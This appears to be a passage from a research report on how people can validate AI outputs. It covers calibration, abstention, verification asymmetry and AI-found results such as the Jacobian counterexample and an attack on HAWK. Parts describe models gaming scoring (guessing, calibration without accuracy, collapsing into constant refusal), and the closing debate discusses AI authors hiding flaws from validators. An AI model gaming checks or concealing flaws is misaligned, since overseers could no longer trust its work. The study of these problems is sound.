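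Some checks are hard to simplify because they require much the same skill as the work itself, as *Ascertaining Learning* observes about university mathematics. Others can go only as fast as cells grow or chemicals react. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, because computers can check much of their work automatically.

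In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory around this difference in costs. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They predict that companies will use AI for these tasks anyway, because the companies keep the gains while other people bear much of the harm.

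The decision rule shows how this could happen. If B = 100, L = 400 and inspection is too expensive, the AI's output should be at least 80% likely to be right before anyone uses it. But if the company would bear only 25 of the 400 in losses, it gains on average by using any output that is more than 20% likely to be right.

Catalini and colleagues also warn that the supply of human validators could shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine versions of it, and automation removes many of the junior jobs where they would get that practice. Their paper presents a theoretical model and doesn't measure how quickly this is happening.

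### Whether the prior odds are arbitrary

All of these calculations start from a prior probability, and a critic could object that an unprecedented claim doesn't have one. Boudreau and colleagues make the related point that it is hard to assign probabilities to novel research in advance, because it involves a kind of uncertainty that only experiments can fully resolve. If one validator gives a claim a prior of 0.1% and another gives it 10%, neither can show that the other is wrong. After the checker passes the claim once, the first validator should give it a probability of about 2% and the second 68%.

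With enough evidence, they would nearly agree. After four independent passes, both would be above 99%. But this works only if the evidence is independent and neither of them started at zero. Zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence can persuade a validator who treats a claim as strictly impossible.

The validators may also not need to agree on a probability. In the example with an inspection cost of 10, any probability between 10% and 97.5% leads to the decision to inspect. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of one of these limits, they can see that their disagreement affects the decision. Lowering the cost of inspection would then often settle what to do, even if they still disagreed about the probability.

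An unprecedented claim can also come from a source with a track record. A validator could check a random sample of an AI system's past claims and use the share that were true as a starting estimate of how likely a new claim is to be true. If none of 100 sampled claims were true, for example, the validator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the past claims were true. This replaces a guess with a measurement, but the validator still has to judge which past claims are similar enough to count. The record may also be out of date if the developer has changed the system.

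Refusing to use probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a claim brings a benefit of 100 if true and a loss of 400 if false, and inspection is impossible. Someone who accepts it is acting as though it were at least 80% likely to be true. The critic can fairly reply that people sometimes have to act without any definite degree of belief. A validator could then use a range of probabilities and see whether the decision changes within it.

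For novel claims, the likelihood ratio may be a bigger problem than the prior. The checker's error rates come from claims already known to be true or false, and it may do much worse on unfamiliar ones. If it passes half of the false claims of a new kind instead of 5%, its likelihood ratio is only 1.9, and a pass raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to less than 2%.

Unpublished discoveries offer one way to test for this. Google DeepMind recounts how the microbiologist José Penadés gave its Co-Scientist system a problem that had taken his team most of a decade to solve. Of the five explanations the system proposed, it ranked the team's unpublished answer first. Penadés could judge the output immediately, while anyone outside his lab would have needed years of work to check it. A validator could test a checker by mixing unpublished results with plausible false ones and counting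 how many of each the checker passes.

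## Calibration and abstention

A validator who can't judge a surprising claim directly can still ask the system for a confidence level. If the system's past claims at 90% confidence were right nine times out of ten, a new claim at 90% starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of its being right. Passing the previous section's checker would then raise the claim's probability to more than 99%.

Confidence can also work as a filter, if the system abstains (declines to answer) when its confidence is low.

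### Calibration and sorting

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The Brier score, used earlier for forecasts of success, also works for stated confidence. Lower scores are better, and a claim made with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

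Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. System A states 50% confidence every time. System B states 90% confidence for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 are right. System C gives the same answers as B, but states 95% confidence for the first group and 85% for the second.

| System | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
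| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The last column, the AUC, measures how well stated confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence gives no help in deciding which answers to take seriously, even to a validator with a record of A's past answers. C has the worst Brier score, but a validator with a record of C's answers could learn to read "95%" as 90% and "85%" as 10%, which would make C as useful as B. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats the AUC as the critical measure of whether a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. It also warns that the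 calibration error depends on how many groups a tester sorts the answers into.

Optimising for calibration alone can produce a model that is well calibrated but always wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a language model whose training rewarded only accurate probabilities. It had a calibration error of 0.005 and an accuracy of zero. A model can get this result by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating almost no confidence in them.

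### When a system should decline

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstention in 1970. A system should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold, p\*, which depends on what each outcome is worth:

p\* = (value of declining − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a right answer − value of a wrong answer)

If a right answer is worth 100, a wrong one −400 and declining 0, the threshold for answering, p\*, is 400/500, or 80%. The same threshold applies to a validator deciding whether to accept a claim when inspecting it would take too many resources. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that only p\* matters for ranking systems, since any two scoring schemes with the same p\* rank them the same way. Testers could therefore publish results for a range of thresholds and let readers pick the one that fits how harmful errors are for them.

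Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. System B has a risk of 50% at full coverage. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 50%, its coverage falls to half and its risk to 10%. C has the same risk as B at full coverage, and a threshold of 90% gives it the same reduction in coverage and risk. No threshold helps A, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Declining half of the questions at random would leave its risk at 50%.

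Calibration comparisons can mislead when models differ in coverage, the share of questions they answer. Among eight older models whose results Ravikumar re-scored, the share of questions left unanswered ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%. A model that answers only the quarter of questions that are easiest for it may look better calibrated than one that attempts them all, just because it avoided the hard ones.

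### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right then earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so declining to answer is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues found in their 2025 paper on hallucination that nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers this way.

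They proposed telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. Declining still scores 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

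Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in each question. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model scores better when it is high and a bold one when it is low, but the question doesn't indicate which approach to take. If the penalty is stated, the same policy is best at every penalty, which is to answer when the chance of being right is above a threshold t set by the penalty, and otherwise decline. They call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by varying t and counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals, without asking the model for a probability.

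### Adoption since 2025

The same team tried out the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), giving 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree.

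Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 stated in the question, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

The four models, which were the leading ones of late 2025, declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

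Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining. When the test launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis now reports a top score of 67, by Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly. This implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly and declined about 9%, so when it didn't produce the right answer, it was still more likely to give a wrong one than to decline.

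In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67% right, which implies about 24% wrong and 9% declined. On these figures, the newer model improved by answering more questions correctly, and it declined about as often as before. Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026, so the two results may come from slightly different tests. In the earlier results, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, presumably because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

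Calibration and abstention now also count in some more general rankings. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, the company changed the headline score of its Decision Index to reward calibrated confidence (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also gave models the option to decline to answer in one of the multiple-choice tests.

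A model that scores well when the penalties for errors are stated may not do as well in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be. The model then has to estimate how much harm a mistake would do.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can be unsure of its answer to an answerable question, or it can face a question that has no answer as asked. For example, someone might ask how much prednisone to give a dog, saying that the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but not how much the dog weighs. More medical knowledge wouldn't help, and the right response is to ask for the weight.

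*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise, and others ask about things nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. In two comparisons between a reasoning model and the model it was built from, abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training should help most. The reasoning models' working often contained expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. Longer reasoning generally improved accuracy but made the models abstain less.

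Two pairs of models from 2024 and 2025 are limited evidence, but a larger comparison found the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six open families. The ordinary versions were better at declining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their working and then continued. Neither study included the frontier models of late 2026.

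Ordinary confidence scores are a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, measuring confidence by the probabilities each model gave to the words of its own answer. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.84, but it separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

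A detector that used the models' internal activity did much better, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a simple program that used only the words in the question reached 0.87, which means much of the detector's success came from differences in phrasing between the two kinds of question. On real questions from Reddit, some of which had a false premise, the detector reached only 0.69 to 0.73. The models' confidence in their own answers was close to useless there, at 0.50 to 0.58.

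Wagner therefore proposes two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this method kept 75% of the correct answers while meeting fixed limits on both kinds of failure. A single confidence threshold that met the same limits kept 31%. The two-threshold method needs access to the model's internal activity, which most users of commercial models don't have.

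False premises are especially dangerous in research because nobody may know yet that they are false. If a scientist asks why a drug slows a disease, but the drug actually has no effect, a model may propose an original and plausible mechanism. High confidence would not be reassuring, since the model could be as fluent about a false premise as about a true one.

### Teaching models to decline

Several teams have trained models with a reward that is highest for a right answer, lower for declining and lowest for a wrong answer. The results vary widely. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.3 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer on questions from medical entrance exams. Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. Nearly half of the questions it stopped answering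 were therefore ones it would have got right.

A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, learned to decline every question. Chow's rule gives a possible explanation. These rewards set the threshold at (0.3 + 1)/2, or 65%, and Granite was right only 47% of the time before training. If it couldn't sort its right answers from its wrong ones, declining everything was the best it could do. Qwen could evidently sort them to some extent, since 82% of the answers it still gave were right. (The test had only about 100 questions, so all these figures are rough.)

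Training can also collapse in this way when a model is capable of better. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trace the problem to how standard methods learn. A model that declines almost every time makes so few attempts that it gets almost no signal to start trying again. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

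where c sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm of the chance of success falls without limit as that chance approaches zero, so the training always pushes back against giving up completely.

With c = 0.8, a small model answered 8.9% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, incorrectly, compared with 79.1% when training rewarded only right answers. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. This is a far better tradeoff than Qwen's, but the more cautious model must have declined at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

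*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to decline more often when the question demands higher confidence, as behavioural calibration requires. Models trained with an earlier method abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the target. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives a model 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. That explanation is more useful to a validator than a bare refusal because it shows what to find out next.

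Models seem to have much of the skill needed to handle unanswerable questions before they are trained to decline them. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a copy of itself that had instructions to decline unanswerable questions. The only training problem was about the cost of a payphone call and left out the initial rate. After ten updates, the share of unanswerable questions that the model handled correctly rose from 47% to 86%, and the improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. The losses on answerable questions were small. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and the model wrongly declined 3.2% of them, up from none.

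### The consistent reasoning paradox

A 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues seems to put a hard limit on systems that never decline to answer. It concerns computer programs that reason consistently, meaning that if a program solves a problem in one wording, it also solves it in every equivalent wording. For example, "Tell me the time!" is equivalent to "What is the time?" As Ravikumar describes the result, any such program that always answers must give wrong answers infinitely often on certain classes of problem, including at least one within basic arithmetic.

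The solution is to sometimes say "I don't know". According to the theorem, a program that reasons consistently and is never wrong must implicitly compute a function that determines when to say this. No boundary fixed in advance is enough, and the program also needs a parameter that controls when it gives up.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to present models because they don't reason consistently in the sense it requires. Rewording a question can change their answers. Ravikumar accepts this and uses the theorem as only one of three reasons for thinking that models need to be better at abstaining.

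A program can also be wrong infinitely often while its error rate falls towards zero, for example if it makes mistakes only on the 10th question, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on. The theorem doesn't imply that a particular answer is likely to be wrong, or that a model which declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 80% will be free of errors. Ravikumar notes that Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that practical methods of this kind compute the function described in their paper.

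### Whether calibration carries over to new questions

Calibration is an average over many claims, so a system can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on the outputs that matter most. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims at 90% confidence, 950 of a familiar kind and 50 of a new kind. If 875 of the familiar claims and 25 of the new ones are right, the total is 900, and the system is perfectly calibrated overall even though only half of its new claims are right.

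A validator who is surprised by a claim made with 90% confidence should check how often the system's surprising claims at that confidence have been right. Without a separate record of these, relying on the 90% means assuming that the system's confidence is as reliable for surprising claims as for others.

Evidence on this assumption from changes of dataset is mixed. Li and Gu's model learned to decline on one arithmetic problem and then did so in other subjects, but most of the unanswerable questions in these tests had the same flaw, missing information. Wagner's internal detector did worse when the kind of question changed. After training on one set of unanswerable questions, it had an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.70 on the Reddit questions. Both studies are about spotting unanswerable questions, which is a different skill from knowing how likely a new answer is to be right.

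Forecasting tests calibration more directly. A model can't have memorised the outcomes of events that haven't happened yet, and anyone can score its probabilities once the events are over. But many forecasting questions are about familiar types of event, such as elections, for which past frequencies are a good guide. A model could be well calibrated on these and still be overconfident about a new mechanism in biology.

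Unpublished research results are closer to what a validator needs. *TheoPhysEval*, for example, could ask each model for its confidence before marking its answers. A stricter test would also need findings that surprised the people who made them.

Such a test needs a fair number of settled cases. Suppose a validator has 20 surprising claims made at 90% confidence and decides to trust the system if at least 17 turn out to be right. A system that is right 90% of the time would fail about 13% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time would pass about 11% of the time. Twenty cases are therefore enough for a rough verdict. Settling them might take a week in mathematics, but if each claim needs a year of laboratory work, the developer will probably have replaced the system before the results are in.

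### How a threshold removes the most novel outputs

Even perfect calibration on new questions wouldn't make a strict threshold a good idea. Suppose a system produces 1,000 conclusions and is calibrated on every kind:

| Kind of conclusion | Number | Stated confidence | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 600 | 97% | 582 |
| Extends known work | 300 | 85% | 255 |
| New and unexpected | 100 | 40% | 40 |

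Without a confidence threshold, 12.3% of the system's conclusions are wrong. Withholding conclusions below 80% confidence reduces this to 7%, and a 90% threshold reduces it to 3%. The 80% threshold already removes all 40 of the correct conclusions that nobody expected, yet the results look like steady progress on a test that counts every question equally.

The system is right to be less confident about new conclusions, but it shouldn't use the same confidence threshold for conclusions of very different value. If a right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 400, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 80%. If a correct new conclusion earns 2,000 points, its threshold is 400/2,400, or about 17%, and the system should report all 100 new conclusions.

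The value of a new idea is hard to know in advance, but a system does not have to guess it if it reports its conclusion with its confidence and lets the validator decide. A claim held with 40% confidence may be too risky to accept without checking but still worth a quick inspection. A system that abstains in effect rejects the claim for the validator, who never learns that there was anything to inspect.

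Abstaining makes more sense when nobody will inspect the output before it takes effect, such as when an AI agent is about to change a company's database. It also loses nothing when inspection requires too many resources, because the validator would have rejected the claim anyway.

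## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Whether to check a claim to which a system assigns 40% confidence depends largely on how much effort the check takes. Some claims take almost no effort to check, even though finding them took enormous effort. This difference, called verification asymmetry, offers the strongest way out of the tradeoff between novelty and predictability, because the validator can compare the answer with the problem whether or not anyone expected that answer.

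The number 8,051, for example, is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them by hand could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would fail with 22 primes before reaching 83. Someone who is told that the answer is 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication, no matter where the answer came from. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two well-chosen 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method can factor their product in a reasonable time on today's computers.

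### Certificates and the class NP

A certificate is extra material, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer cheap to check. The number 83 is a certificate for the claim that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90. Computer scientists use certificates to define NP, a class of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if some checking program meets three conditions:

- if the right answer is yes, the program accepts at least one certificate
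- if the right answer is no, the program accepts no certificate
- the number of steps it takes is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube

A failed certificate doesn't show that the answer is no. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, either no valid certificate exists or someone supplied the wrong one. For example, a validator who finds that 79 doesn't divide 8,051 hasn't ruled out 83, which does.

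NP includes every problem that a program can solve within the same kind of time limit without a certificate, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether NP includes any other problems. In this setting, checking is never harder than solving, but a validator who can't solve the problem still depends on getting a good certificate.

The definition of NP also treats yes and no answers differently, since it requires a short, easily checked certificate only when the answer is yes. One can show that something exists by producing it, but showing that nothing of the kind exists means ruling out every candidate. A completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would always work for very large sudokus with no solution. Anyone can confirm that a program crashes on a particular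 input by running it, but the claim that it never crashes covers every possible input.

Some negative claims have short certificates. To show that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 80, it is enough to give the factorisation 83 × 97 and evidence that both numbers are prime. A formal proof can also certify a negative claim, if someone can find one.

### Verifier's law

Easy checking also affects what AI systems learn to do. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its better attempts, so it needs some way to score them. Wei lists five conditions that make this work well:

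- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes only seconds
- it is possible to check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them

A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. For other tasks, checking is not much easier than doing the work. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Checking can also be harder. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

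Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of tests for a programming problem. Someone has to know the answer already to write an answer key, so a key is no use for an open question. Tests can be more useful, because a program can pass them even if it works in a way nobody anticipated.

Wei's prediction that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify seems too strong. A password can be guessed, and a guess is very easy to check, but a wrong guess gives no clue about how close it was. Wei also makes a narrower prediction that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions, and the fifth condition excludes passwords.

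Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks. But he also observes that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular unless it meets the first four conditions. The record therefore shows that AI improves quickly on checkable tasks, but provides much less evidence about how slowly it improves on others. If the law is roughly right, that helps validators, because AI will tend to be most capable where its answers are easiest to check.

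### Measuring the gap in web research

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured how much easier it is to check an answer than to find it for AI systems that answer questions by searching the web. In one question, the system must identify a video game from 1992 using clues about other games in its series, such as that the fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub. The system has to search among a huge number of games to find the right one, but it can check a proposed game by looking up only a few facts.

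The team measured how many times, on average, each model used its search tool to find an answer and to check one. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find, BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart, and GAIA tests more general assistant tasks.

| Test | Qwen3-2507: find / check | K2: find / check | GLM-4.5: find / check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | 32.4 / 11.3 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 75.3 / 18.0 |
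| BrowseComp-zh | 18.8 / 9.7 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 48.3 / 9.0 |
| GAIA | 9.7 / 7.9 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 17.4 / 10.6 |

Finding an answer took more effort than checking it in every case, but the ratio ranged from about 6 to 1 for K2 on BrowseComp-zh to almost 1 to 1 for K2 on GAIA. The gap was generally larger when finding an answer took more searching.

Checking answers also improved the results. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5 got 35.7% right when it answered each question eight times and took the most common answer. Answering 32 times raised this to 40.8% but required about 560 more searches per question. Having a second copy of the model check the original eight answers raised accuracy to 45% with only about 100 more searches per question.

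The checks were easy to run but far from perfect. For 67% of the questions, at least one of GLM-4.5's 32 answers was right, so a perfect checker that examined all 32 could have found a right answer to each of those questions.

### A counterexample in a social media post

Two AI results from 2026 were much easier to check conclusively. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra usually dated to 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant is calculated from a map's rates of change. Wherever it isn't zero, the map can be undone nearby. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map.

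On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found using the company's model Claude Fable. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces his post on X, which contains the entire map. It turns the numbers x, y and z into

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

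The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term except z is zero. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0), as does (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

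The validator also has to check that the determinant is the same at every point. Although there are infinitely many points, the validator can prove this with ordinary algebra, because all the terms containing x, y or z cancel and leave −2.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why such a map would be very hard to find by brute force. A typical map of this size would have to satisfy 1,329 equations for its determinant to be constant, while a polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao says the formula looks like "a massive miracle" when presented without explanation. Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, but nobody needed it to confirm the counterexample.

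In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result with a proof assistant and extended it to every higher dimension. The entry is dated 21 July, a day after the announcement. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, and if it is true there, someone will have to find a proof, because no list of points can show it.

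### An attack that anyone can run

The other result was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people sign messages with a secret key so that others can check the signatures with a public key. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

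A sceptic can test the attack without understanding any of the mathematics. They can create a new pair of keys, give the program only the public one, and see whether it returns a secret key that works. The expected running time is about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026).

This test works only for HAWK-256, because larger versions would still take far too long to break. The claim that the larger versions are weaker than their designers thought rests on a mathematical argument. Van Gent and Pulles had already shown in *HAWK* that knowing a certain kind of symmetry in the scheme's underlying structure would halve its bits of security. Mythos found such a symmetry. The earlier theorem had turned the vague question of whether HAWK was secure into a search for something that people could check.

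HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had time to check it before publication. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that HAWK wasn't completely broken, but that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. He also said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later that week. The attack was therefore less surprising than the Jacobian counterexample, but just as useful to a validator who wanted to know whether HAWK-256 was weak.

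Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This attack would take about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it. The model found it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers, who weren't cryptographers, then took nearly a month to become confident it was right. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls verification "extremely easy" for the HAWK attack but not for the AES one. It adds that models are much better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. So an AI result can be harder to check than to find, even in a field where other results from the same model are easy to check.

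### Is checking easier in general?

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people have drawn too broad a lesson from NP. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier than finding in general. This argument is correct, though limited, and it means that a validator can't assume that answers to a new kind of task will be easier to check than to find.

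Wentworth's example is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no method can correctly decide whether every program halts. The example holds when the checker receives an arbitrary program with no explanation, but it is weaker when the author has to supply a reason. For instance, the author can point out that a program has no loops or other repetition, so it must halt. A commenter offers the product of two large primes, which is easy to make but hard to recognise unless whoever made it also provides the primes.

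Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that a validator can send unclear answers back. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, they can refuse any program that doesn't obviously halt. This works when a clearer answer exists and the validator can tell that the first one is unclear. But some good ideas may have no clear form yet, and sending those back is a false rejection. The strategy is therefore safer for routine work, which has many acceptable answers, than for a discovery that may have only one form.

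Wentworth answered that the author may be trying to fool the validator. An optimising author looks for work that seems clear but is wrong, which the validator won't think to send back. The validator has to look everywhere, because the author needs only one unnoticed flaw. Repeated tries against a flawed validator can also let wrong work through. In an experiment in Reddy M and Karmakar's *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned scorer's choices eventually got worse as the number of candidate programs grew, while choices made by running the programs kept improving.

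Wentworth's point therefore applies to checks that rely on an impression of quality and to claims that no flaw exists, but it doesn't apply to a sound certificate. For example, a reader can check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, and the author's cleverness can't change the result.

Christiano responded that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, even if it was very hard to find. Validators could therefore use other AI systems to look for flaws, which is also the idea behind debate between AI systems. Some programmers compete to write harmless-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and Christiano found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown where to look. If people still dispute a security hole, the person who found it can settle the matter by breaking in.

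Wentworth doubted that examples like these show much, because people would usually fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm. He suggested that juries are a sign of such flaws, since they are unreliable even though they hear each side point out the other's mistakes. A commenter objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons, such as not understanding the legal standard. Christiano proposed a better test than either side's intuition, which is to look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, especially in software, where running the code can reveal the truth.

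Even if every reported flaw is easy to confirm, an output with no reported flaws may still have some. Suppose that 20% of outputs have a serious flaw and that an AI critic finds it 90% of the time. When the critic finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. If the author is good at hiding flaws and the critic finds only 30% of them, the chance is still about 15%. Christiano's argument is strongest for rejecting bad work. Accepting work because the critic found nothing also requires knowing how good the critic is at finding the kinds of flaws the work might have.

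### Writing down what counts as right

A check is only as good as its specification, the exact statement of what an output must satisfy. Suppose a validator wants a program to sort a list of customers by name, and tests only whether the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification should also require the output to contain the same customers as the input. A specification can also be too strict. If two customers share a name and the test requires them to be in a particular order, it may reject a program that sorts correctly.

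Other people wrote the specifications for the Jacobian conjecture and HAWK long before the AI results. For new tasks, developers increasingly ask language models to write the tests or the list of acceptable answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models are much better at judging a given answer than at defining the full set of acceptable ones.

In one experiment, models saw 15 words and a simple rule, such as having at least eight letters. They either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fitted. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model includes most of the right words and few wrong ones. When reviewing a list, models were also six to seven times more likely to spot a wrong item the experimenters had added than a right one they had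 removed.

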